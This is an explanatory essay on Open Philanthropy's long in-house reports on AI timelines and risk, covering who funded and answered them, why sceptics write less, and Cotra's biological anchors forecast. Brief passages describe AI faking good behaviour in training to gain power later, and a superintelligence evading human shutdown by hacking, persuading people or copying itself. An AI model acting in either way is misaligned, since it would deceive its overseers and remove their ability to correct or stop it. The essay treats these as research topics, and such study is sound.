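# Philanthropically funded long reports on AI timelines and risk, and who answered them

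## What the reports are and who paid for them

Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking foundation, published a series of very long reports by its own employees on the future of artificial intelligence. They tried to estimate when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world economy, how quickly that change would happen once it started, and whether AI systems might take power away from people. At least one author spent more than a year on a single report. People who disagreed with the results needed time to answer 200 pages, and somebody had to pay for that time.

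### The foundation and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

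The new name came with a plan to advise many donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years on the foundation's advice, mostly to global health. When the AI reports came out, the foundation still worked mainly with Good Ventures. One early exception was Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Holden Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that Delo had agreed in 2019 to provide initially about $5 million a year for grants meant to improve the long-run future. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped lead it until he left in April 2024.

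### Why a grantmaker wanted its own answers

The foundation funds causes as different as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. It recommended over $200 million in grants in 2019, and Coefficient Giving reports a figure of over $650 million for 2022. Such a funder has no common measure of success for deciding how much each cause should get. The right split depends in part on facts about AI that nobody has established. Preparing for AI is urgent if it could remake the economy within twenty years, but much of that spending comes too early if the change is a century away.

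Open Philanthropy was interested in "transformative AI", its term for AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns only consequences, so a system would not have to think like a person to qualify, and matching human intelligence would not be enough if the system changed little. In 2016 the foundation put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that this felt very bold at the time. The historical comparison is too loose for forecasting. In the foundation's 2021 growth report, Tom Davidson explained that his colleague Ajeya Cotra had tied the term to the growth of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. Some of the reports instead forecast artificial general intelligence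 (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level abilities across the board, which would not necessarily arrive at the same time as transformative AI.

Karnofsky called the research crucial both for dividing money between the long-run future and nearer needs and for choosing among causes within the long-run share. He also repeated an earlier statement that the foundation might well put more than half of all its available capital into the long-run share, so the research was relevant to decisions about billions of dollars.

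Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the foundation's work on AI governance, described a further difficulty in a 2020 blog post that Berger and Oehlsen quote. Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise that risk by handing the lead to countries with lower safety standards. A well-meant grant can therefore do harm. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022), Muehlhauser argued that a lack of strategic clarity held back work on AI risk more than it held back work on biological risk, and he recommended long analytical reports as one remedy.

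### How a worldview investigation differs from a journal article

Open Philanthropy called these reports "worldview investigations", using "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Karnofsky's plan for 2019 was to identify the debatable beliefs behind the foundation's choices, closely examine the arguments for and against them, and publish the results in a form that outsiders could understand and criticise. He wrote that it would be a major benefit if either critics changed the foundation's mind or the foundation changed theirs. The reports were therefore funded partly to attract criticism.

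The work went slowly, and a year later Karnofsky reported that it had been "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions spanned several fields and didn't fit the methods of any, so analysts had to learn the literature in each without becoming experts, spend a lot of time collecting comments from specialists, and keep deciding which sub-questions to study in depth. The team had started on a number of AI questions but narrowed them to one: whether there was a strong case that transformative AI could reasonably arrive within a couple of decades. Karnofsky also considered the area very hard to hire for.

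*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) lists the ways it differs from a journal article. Carlsmith gave weight to experts' intuitions and speculations, and to factual claims by experts that he had not checked. His literature reviews were not comprehensive, he discussed unpublished papers where they seemed credible, and he based his conclusions on his own overall judgement. A neuroscience referee would object to most of that, but Carlsmith wanted to inform decisions that the foundation had to make before conclusive evidence existed, rather than settle a scientific question. He compensated by disclosing an unusual amount, including long endnotes and published notes of his conversations with experts, which the experts had approved.

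The reports were also reviewed differently from journal papers. A journal editor normally picks the referees and doesn't tell the author who they are. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, then had seven named readers comment on early drafts and six unnamed neuroscientists on a later one. He warned that he had not tried to make his experts a representative sample, and that the way he found them plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates of how much computation the brain does. Lower estimates tend to make powerful AI look closer, so the possible bias was toward making the foundation's AI spending look urgent. Readers can allow for this bias because he disclosed it, but the disclosure doesn't remove it.

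The author's employer was also the first user of the report. The brain project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, though Carlsmith stressed that the conclusions were his own. No editor imposed a limit on length, and the next table shows how long the reports became.

### The six main reports

| Report | Author | Date | Question | Length or form |
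|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computation | Joseph Carlsmith | 11 September 2020 | How much computing power is enough to match the human brain? | About 470,000 characters as a web page |
| Biological anchors | Ajeya Cotra | 18 September 2020 (draft) | When will it be affordable to train transformative AI? | Over 200 pages with appendices |
| Semi-informative priors | Tom Davidson | 25 March 2021 | What does the history of other technologies suggest about the date of AGI? | Full report and a summary post |
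| Explosive growth | Tom Davidson | 25 June 2021 | Could the world economy grow by more than 30% a year by 2100? | 95 pages in print |
| Power-seeking AI | Joseph Carlsmith | 2021 (draft) | Could AI systems seek power over people, with catastrophic results? | Long report, with a shorter version in 2023 |
| Takeoff speeds | Tom Davidson | January 2023 (draft) | How long from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all? | Draft report and an interactive model |

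All six reports appear in Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. The page count for Cotra's report comes from *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Most of the replies examined below are to Cotra's report, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking, and Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

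Carlsmith's brain report supplied an input to Cotra's. He measured computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), or basic arithmetic steps per second, and compared four ways of estimating the brain's equivalent. One estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. Another takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

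In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) ignored the technical details of AI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains, his basic model treats each calendar year as one trial at building AGI, with the same probability *p* of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a yearly chance of 1% gives about 18% over twenty years. Davidson drew plausible values of *p* from the record of other technologies. His central estimate was about a 20% chance that someone develops AGI by 2100.

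In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson adapted Cotra's approach to ask how gradually very capable AI would arrive. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a long summary on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the main result as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Davidson had the core of the model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent roughly another year extending and checking it.

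The later reports build on the earlier ones. Cotra used Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power, and Davidson's takeoff model borrowed from Cotra. A serious fault in an early report could in principle undermine the later ones, but a critic of the takeoff report might have to read several hundred pages to trace an assumption to its source.

How far the reports governed the foundation's spending is disputed. Open Philanthropy says that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra asked readers not to share her key graphics on social media, partly because her conclusions did not yet represent the foundation's view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that badly reasoned beliefs about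 timelines and risk "were in control of funding". He gave Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as examples and invited people to prove him wrong. The disclaimers do not fully answer him, because Karnofsky had said beforehand that the research was crucial for dividing up the budget, and a report can shift a budget without anyone adopting its numbers as policy. But Yudkowsky claims that these beliefs controlled funding, not merely influenced it, and to establish that he would need to show grants that the foundation made or refused because of the reports' estimates.

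### Four ways of paying for analysis

Open Philanthropy employees wrote all six reports, although Karnofsky's original plan had allowed for contractors and grantees as authors. People sometimes say the foundation "commissioned" the reports, which suggests a contract with an outside scholar, but mostly a manager had assigned a question to a salaried analyst. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says that the foundation asked Cotra in 2020 to produce a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra was already on the staff by then and, by her own account in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, worked on the report mainly from about May 2019 to July 2020.

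Paying a researcher a salary lets them work on one report for a long time, including the false starts and the months of collecting comments after the argument is finished. It also lets the employer choose the question.

Open Philanthropy has also paid for analysis through grants to research groups that hire their own staff and run their own studies. Karnofsky and Berger report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that it made a major grant in 2021 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing. Grantees need not agree with the funder or with each other. Berger and Oehlsen cite two grantees whose papers presented opposing evidence on whether language models help people make biological weapons. This is some evidence that a grant does not dictate a finding, although the funder still decides which groups receive money for research.

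A reviewer's fee buys much less work. An outsider reads a finished draft and writes an assessment, perhaps over some days, after the report's author has already set the terms of the discussion. Many reviewers are unpaid. Carlsmith's acknowledgements in the brain report thank dozens of people and mention no fees. Here, "solicited review" means any written assessment that the author or funder asked for, paid or unpaid, so whether the reviewer was paid has to be established separately in each case.

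Open Philanthropy announced a contest for essays on AI in March 2023. Entrants to such a contest do all the work first and earn nothing unless they win, so people with savings or a tolerant employer can enter more easily.

Some labour doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Epoch AI coded Davidson's takeoff model and ran its simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. More work therefore went into that report than the author's salary reflects. The same is probably true of the brain report, which involved thirty-odd experts and people who helped with research, citations and conversation notes.

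### Where the authors went, and what replaced the reports

Davidson has left the foundation and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation. His staff page there, *Tom Davidson*, gives this title and also lists a spell at the British government's AI Security Institute. He still works on the same subject. In August 2025 he and Tom Houlden published an estimate of how fast and how large an "intelligence explosion" driven by software alone would be, and in September 2026 he argued that data shortages would slow such an explosion but not prevent it.

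Cotra moved from writing reports to running grants. By October 2023 she led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, according to an *AMA* (an online question session) that its staff held for job applicants. A year later the foundation described her as a senior program officer and Carlsmith as a senior research analyst. Carlsmith had written another long report in 2023, on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later.

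There is little sign that the foundation still produces worldview investigations like its earlier ones. When Berger and Oehlsen set out its approach to AI in 2025, they described a programme of grants. They listed frameworks for forecasting timelines and takeoff speeds among the kinds of work they find valuable, some of which the foundation has funded. The announcement of the foundation's new name later that year focuses on pooled funds and advice to donors. Neither text mentions a new in-house report on when transformative AI will arrive. This omission doesn't prove that the foundation has stopped producing such reports, and staff may well write them for internal use. But Davidson's recent papers, which continue the work he did at the foundation, carry another organisation's name.

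### Measuring a reply

Here, a reply has comparable depth to a report if it examines that report's premises, model or data in detail, whatever the reply's length. Ten pages that replace one of Cotra's inputs and recalculate her dates would qualify, but a book arguing that nobody can forecast technology would not, even if it were right, because it doesn't examine the report's own reasoning.

A reply can take little time. Cotra released her quantitative model as Python code and linked it to a forecasting platform where readers could compare estimates for its parameters. Epoch AI built a web page where anyone can change the inputs to the takeoff model and see how the results change. A critic with a better estimate for an input can therefore reply in an afternoon. Disputing the model's structure takes much longer, so a salary ought to make the most difference there.

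Seeing whether it did requires the same facts about each exchange: how long the author worked, how long the text is, who paid, who reviewed it before publication, who replied, and what the author revised afterwards. Some of these are hard to establish. The author may not have spent all the elapsed months working on the report, and a published review may come from within the foundation. David Roodman, whose model of long-run economic growth the foundation published in 2020, reviewed Cotra's draft in April of that year, five months before it became public, and his review was added to a public folder only later, as *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* records. Revisions are the hardest to interpret, because a changed forecast is evidence of a critic's influence only where the author gives the critic's argument as a reason. Cotra changed her forecast in 2022, but two years of new AI systems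 had arrived in the meantime.

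## The claim that critics lack the pay and the motive to answer

When few people answer a 200-page report in detail, the report may be sound, or few people may have had the time or the wish to answer it. In *Motivation gaps* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued for the second explanation. He was writing about the whole debate over AI and human survival, not Open Philanthropy's reports in particular. He published the post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has close ties to Open Philanthropy.

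### Why the worried side writes more

titotal doubts that AI threatens human survival, but he conceded that much of the criticism of that idea was hostile or lazy and very unlikely to convince anyone who held it. His example was a magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar attacking effective altruism, which he thought muddled and needlessly nasty. To explain why critics so often write like this, he told a story about religion, adding that he did not mean to call effective altruism one.

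titotal, an atheist, imagines a man named Dave who has never thought about whether God exists. Two polite Christians knock on his door with brochures, prepared arguments and a large organisation behind them. Dave waits for the atheists to call too, but none come, and when he looks for them online he finds a forum full of crude jokes. He concludes that God is probably real. titotal thinks Dave has overlooked the difference in motive. Anyone who believes that unbelievers face eternal torment has a strong reason to knock on doors, while an atheist has almost none, so Dave would have met the same contrast whether or not God existed.

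The argument about AI has the same steps. People who think AI may well kill everyone have an obvious duty to act, so they found organisations, raise money, hire staff and prepare answers to the usual objections. People who think the danger is negligible have no such duty, and though the alarm may irritate them, climate change or global poverty will seem more pressing. If a policy such as a six-month pause in AI development affects them, they can oppose it without rebutting the theory behind it. A newcomer who compares the two sides therefore finds full-time professionals on one and hobbyists on the other, and would find the same even if the alarm were mistaken.

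The hobbyists are also unrepresentative of doubters, because doubt alone doesn't drive anyone to write. Those who do write usually have another motive, and titotal lists moral outrage, party politics, money, personal dislike, amusement and the urge to correct an error. Most of these damage the writing, since angry people write angrily and people who want to amuse their friends don't bother to be fair. He admits to some dislike of prominent figures in effective altruism and says he writes mainly because he finds debunking fun.

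None of this shows that the less motivated side is right. The scientists who warned that CFC gases were destroying the ozone layer cared more than their opponents and were correct. titotal also grants that the theory does not explain why effective altruists settled on AI over other threats to humanity, and only partly explains why many AI researchers are afraid. titotal asks readers to discount one kind of evidence, the apparent quality of each side's case.

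If doubters have little motive to answer, climate change looks like a counterexample, because people who deny it run a well-funded campaign. titotal replies that fossil fuel companies stood to lose billions of dollars and that the issue became partisan in the United States. So doubters' motive depends on how much they stand to lose if the other side succeeds, which can change over time.

titotal thinks criticism from effective altruists themselves, which is more polite and uses familiar vocabulary, can only partly fill the gap. Readers trust critics who already agree with them about nearly everything, so an error the whole group shares can survive a lot of internal debate. As AI takes up more of the movement's attention, people who care mainly about global health can leave for a health charity, and the movement loses their criticism. Many of those who remain depend on the movement for their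 jobs and friendships.

### How large the funding gap was

titotal put funding for AI safety at half a billion dollars, spread over dozens of organisations with hundreds of full-time employees. He counted roughly zero organisations devoted to scepticism about AI risk, and had trouble thinking of more than a tiny handful of people who earned much of their income from it. These are one blogger's estimates from April 2024, and he leaves open whether the half billion is a yearly figure.

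The comparison probably overstates the imbalance. By his own account, only "a decent fraction" of the safety staff work on advocacy, and much of the rest do technical research that takes the danger as given. A count of dedicated sceptical organisations also leaves out professors, who are paid whatever they conclude about AI. The funding gap was also much smaller for Open Philanthropy's reports, since only a few analysts wrote them.

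In a comment on *Motivation gaps*, Larks disputed the role of pay altogether, writing that many early advocates on threats to human survival lost money and social standing through their work, and that careful writers on both sides are driven by a dedication to truth that no salary creates. This history counts against the idea that depth requires funding, but not against the idea that it requires a motive. The early advocates worked for nothing because they believed the stakes were enormous, and a sceptic has no equivalent belief. David T, another commenter, thought that without paid posts the worried side would have produced blogs instead of a body of research. If so, pay determines how much people who already have a motive to write can finish.

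Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that critics lacked a motive, because AI companies and their investors have an immense financial interest in keeping fears of extinction from gaining political power. He conceded that careful argument might not be their best tactic, since it would draw attention to the subject. titotal had anticipated the point, arguing that such fears had not yet threatened anybody's profits in 2024 and that some regulation could even help large companies by burdening small competitors. He expected company money to reach the sceptics once regulation was strong enough to constrain the companies.

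When Cotra released her draft in 2020, no law restricting AI companies was based on her forecast, so a company had little reason to pay for a rebuttal. Greenblatt's objection therefore applies more strongly to later silence than to silence in the years when the reports came out.

### Time and motive are separate obstacles

A critic may lack paid time, not care enough, or fear offending a funder. Any one of these obstacles can stop a critic even if the other two would not, and each needs a different remedy, though people often treat them as one problem.

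David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises effective altruism, wrote in a comment on *Motivation gaps* that he needed at least a year to write anything good about the movement. He was in a research-only post and spent half his research time on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. That comes to about six months of full-time work, mostly spent learning what other people had already written. A commenter named Rebecca replied that a thoughtful opinion piece doesn't take years of study, and doubted that an academic paper does either. She is surely right about opinion pieces, but Thorstad's figure is more realistic for a critic of Cotra's report, who has to understand neuroscience estimates, trends in computing costs and the training of AI models before disputing how Cotra combined them.

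Even a salaried academic may be unable to spend time on replies, because universities reward original papers more. Richard Y. Chappell, also a philosopher, wrote under the same post that he once sent the journal *Ethics* a reply to an article it had published. The referees agreed with his criticisms but rejected the reply, saying that the points were obvious and the journal should never have accepted the original. Few journals will consider a reply to an article published elsewhere, so Chappell now posts his on his blog. A reply to a report on a foundation's website would probably be even harder to publish, since no journal published the original.

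Paying for a person's time doesn't help if the person isn't interested. A commenter called Jason suggested reading titotal's argument narrowly, as a claim that high motivation is necessary but not sufficient for careful work. Jason added that highly motivated opponents may sensibly choose other methods. Someone who wants to stop AI regulation will reach more voters by mocking its supporters than by polishing a critique.

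People worried about AI risk also lack a motive to answer some work. David T gave the example of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who harshly dismisses much of the AI safety movement online and also publishes rigorous papers on her own research interests. He wrote that effective altruists answer her online remarks, but nobody produces high-quality rebuttals of her papers. If he is right, a well-funded community can leave serious work unanswered because that work is unrelated to its concerns.

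### Fear of offending a funder

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had enough time and motive to take a paper through 28 versions, but they met a different obstacle in how colleagues treated them. They described this treatment in *Democratising Risk* (2021), an account they posted alongside the paper. The paper criticised research on existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, for lacking a rigorous and safe method. They objected in particular to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which in their view builds contestable moral values into the analysis of risk.

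More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of them sought out by Cremer and Kemp as likely sceptics. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the argument. Others questioned the pair's rigour or intentions, and some tried to prevent publication. According to Cremer and Kemp, these were often senior scholars, who said in private that criticising central figures in the movement could cut off money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp say they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. Other people thanked them privately and asked not to be named.

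Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether the fear was justified, and several funders quickly replied that it was not. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, offered to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. A grantmaker other commenters call Nick said that such a paper would not count against anyone in his own decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". One of the two later said that their experience with the foundation's staff also suggested the fear was unjustified, and that the harm came from researchers lower down who acted on it.

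This is good evidence that people were afraid, but poor evidence that Open Philanthropy punished critics. Fear alone could still reduce criticism, because a junior researcher who believes that a critical paper will end their funding has the same reason to stay quiet whether or not the belief is true. A promise from the funder not to punish critics may not help if the person who decides on the researcher's next contract still believes the warning.

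Some commenters thought *Democratising Risk* had deserved its rough reception. One of them, Rubi, wrote that it covered too many subjects and ignored well-known counterarguments, including the case for speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. Rubi thought it would be a terrible sign if people lost funding for criticising the dominant view, but perfectly proper if they lost it for criticising it badly. The authors replied that critics were asking them both to narrow the paper and to answer more objections. Other participants pointed out that Rubi's distinction is difficult to apply in practice, because a funder who disagrees with a paper will find it hard to judge its quality.

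The effect of fear is also hard to measure and easy to overstate, because the criticism it prevents never appears. Cremer and Kemp did publish, under their own names, and they were criticising a research field in general rather than one of the foundation's six reports. Their experience shows that fear can make criticism slow and painful, but not that anyone withheld a detailed reply to Cotra, Carlsmith or Davidson.

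### Few sceptical papers in the academic literature

University researchers depend less on a single funder, so their journals should contain the missing replies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found few there. Scholars such as Nick Bostrom have set out the case for worry at length, while the case against it appears mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. The paper names a 2022 article by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Swoboda and colleagues rely on their knowledge of the field rather than a count of publications. They cite Thorstad, for instance, only for a blog post, although he was already turning his criticism into an academic paper in 2024.

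The seven authors then did part of the sceptics' work for them by writing out three popular arguments, each as premises and a conclusion, and testing them.

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction feeds hype, lets technology executives dominate policy, and so distracts from harms that AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for these causal links. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and American politicians kept passing measures against present harms such as deepfakes. According to the argument from human frailty, AI can endanger humanity only through human recklessness or error, which society has good reason to reduce anyway, so nobody needs to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues answered that some scenarios don't depend on human frailty, unless "frailty"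 is stretched to cover every possible mistake. Working out which mistakes matter may also require studying the extreme cases.

According to the checkpoints argument, people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system, such as by not building it, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. The authors replied that an AI far smarter than any human could get past the later checkpoints by hacking, persuading people or copying itself. Stopping it earlier would require companies to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023.

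Titotal's theory makes it easy to overlook another explanation, which these results give some support: critics have published little because they have no good answer. The support is limited because the three arguments come from remarks to journalists and short essays, and their failure is weak evidence about what a paid critic could produce in six months. The three arguments also don't address the reasoning behind the foundation's forecasts. For example, talk of extinction could distract politicians even if every date in Cotra's report were right.

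The reply to the checkpoints argument also depends on large assumptions. Swoboda and colleagues start from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, and infer that it could probably defeat human controls. A sceptic may doubt that any such system will exist, or that intelligence gives that much power in practice. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause. His affiliation doesn't invalidate the analysis, whose premises anyone can check, but it means that a campaigner against AI risk helped write one of the more careful statements of the sceptical case.

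### How much an unanswered report proves

titotal suggests that readers correct for the imbalance by imagining how strong the weaker side's case would be if it also had a hundred full-time advocates. He calls this a tough mental exercise, and it is risky as well, because anyone can imagine a brilliant rebuttal that nobody could actually write. A calculation with made-up numbers gives a more modest correction.

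Suppose that 95% of sound reports never receive a deep rebuttal, and that because critics are scarce, 80% of flawed reports don't receive one either. The lack of a rebuttal then favours soundness by 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.19 to 1. A reader who began at even odds and learned that a report had gone unanswered should raise their estimate that it is sound only from 50% to 54%.

Suppose instead that well-paid critics examine every report and only 20% of flawed reports go unanswered. A sound report is then 4.75 times as likely as a flawed one to go unanswered (0.95 to 0.20), and the same reader should be 83% confident that an unanswered report is sound. But people paid to find fault may attack sound reports too. The last row of the table therefore assumes that half of all sound reports also receive a long, detailed attack.

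| Illustrative case | Sound reports left unanswered | Flawed reports left unanswered | What silence is worth, for soundness | What a rebuttal is worth, for a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few critics | 95% | 80% | 1.19 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Well-paid, discriminating critics | 95% | 20% | 4.75 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Well-paid critics who attack most things | 50% | 20% | 2.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

When critics are scarce, a reader learns much more from a deep rebuttal than from the lack of one. Silence should barely change the reader's view, and it is no reason to assume that someone could write a devastating reply. When a funder pays for attacks, the existence of a rebuttal means little, and the reader has to judge its content.

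titotal's other remedies try to increase the supply of criticism. He asks readers to pick the usable arguments out of hostile articles, and to give a good sceptical article more prominence than an equally good one from the worried side. He calls this "somewhat unfair treatment" and warns that some of his recommendations would benefit him personally. He complains that Wenar's article drew a mass discussion and several follow-up posts while Thorstad's peer-reviewed work drew a few comments, which teaches critics that rudeness pays. He also favours paying people to study the question whatever they already think, as one institute had done with skilled forecasters. Prizes seem to him a weaker remedy than a steady salary.

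### What each explanation predicts

If critics mainly lack paid time, we should expect funding to produce detailed replies from people who already disagreed but lacked the time, and unpaid critics to dispute mostly single inputs rather than the structure of the models. A thorough structural critique written unpaid in someone's spare time would count against this explanation.

If critics mainly lack motive, an open offer of money should attract mostly people who already care about AI risk, many of whom accept the reports' premises, so a funder would have to recruit doubters directly. People chosen for an unrelated skill and paid to read the arguments should be more sceptical than the reports' authors. Unpaid critics should be few and have unusual reasons for writing, and their number should grow as the reports' conclusions begin to cost other people money.

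If fear of the funder keeps critics quiet, tenured professors, people with careers in other fields and pseudonymous bloggers should criticise freely, while researchers who depend on the funder should say less in public than in private. More money from the same funder would do little to change this and might make it worse. This explanation is weaker if reviewers paid by the funder publish severe criticism under their own names.

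If critics have no good answer, then those with pay, interest and safety should still produce long texts, but their objections would fail on inspection and the reports' authors would find little to correct. An unrevised report supports this explanation only when the objections to it are weak, because an author can also refuse to concede a real mistake.

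## The biological anchors forecast of when transformative AI would arrive

In her draft report, Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating the year in which a project could first afford the computing needed to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. Cotra did most of the work over about fourteen months, finishing that part in July 2020, a month after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3.

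The foundation reviewed the report internally, and Cotra posted it in September 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in advanced AI. She warned that her numbers were still changing and that she had not fully incorporated comments received since July. The report was still a draft when she discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), and when Epoch AI published a guide to its roughly 200 pages in 2022.

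### How much computation a transformative model needs

Carlsmith's brain estimate is in FLOP/s, a measure of speed, while the computation needed to train an AI system is a total number of arithmetic steps, or FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making a brain. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called biological anchors, and Epoch AI describes six of them.

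The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs between birth and age 32. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, over roughly a billion seconds, gives about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor is 10^28, ten thousand times higher, partly because the devices people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because the raw figure implied that some existing systems should already have been transformative when they weren't.

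The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems since neurons first evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestral creatures were alive at any time and that they computed as much as a nematode worm on average, and estimated the total at about 10^41 FLOP.

The other four anchors start from the brain's speed. Three of them, the neural network anchors, assume that a transformative model would process information about as fast as a brain and would have as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as today's neural networks have at that speed. The genome anchor instead sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in human DNA. For all four, the training total is a product:

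training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text means three or four words. Cotra based the number of data points needed for training on experiments with language models, in which that number grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so doubling a model's size requires about 1.7 times as much data.

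The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research project might get none for months. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the report and split the possible lengths into three bands: one second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about 12 days, and 12 days to about 32 years.

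| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Time for better algorithms to halve it | Limit on the total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | about 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 35%, shared with long horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | about 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | about 1,000-fold |
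| Neural network, long horizon | shared with short horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | about 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | about 100,000-fold |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The medians are rough, and Epoch AI's guide centres the short and long horizons on 10^32 and 10^37 instead. Each anchor is a wide probability distribution around its median, so the combined estimate spans more than twenty orders of magnitude.

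### When a project could afford it

Three trends bring the requirement within reach. If *R* is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, a project can afford the model in year *t* once

*R* ≤ *A*(*t*) × *H*(*t*) × *S*(*t*)

where *A* is the improvement in algorithms since 2020, *H* is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and *S* is the most that anyone will spend on computation for one training run.

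Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes passages from the report in which Cotra says that she had neither read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert on the question, and that she considered her price forecasts the most likely of her estimates to be knowably mistaken.

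Her spending forecast began with a $1 billion training run in 2025 and rose to about $100 billion for one in 2040. She based the 2040 figure on company finances. Each of the largest technology firms held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and might borrow up to half its market value of about $1 trillion, so a single firm could put hundreds of billions into a transformative project. The final training run would take between a tenth and a half of that. In the long run, she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, after comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

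Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on a transformative model because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built, so she lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years.

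The calculation below uses the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight of any single anchor, to show how the parts of the forecast combine. It uses her values but assumes that algorithms stop improving abruptly when they reach their limit and that spending stays at $100 billion after 2040.

| | 2020 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^20 |
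| Improvement in algorithms | none | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Median requirement (FLOP) | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Price of meeting it | $300 quadrillion | $1.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Available for one run | | $100 billion | $100 billion |

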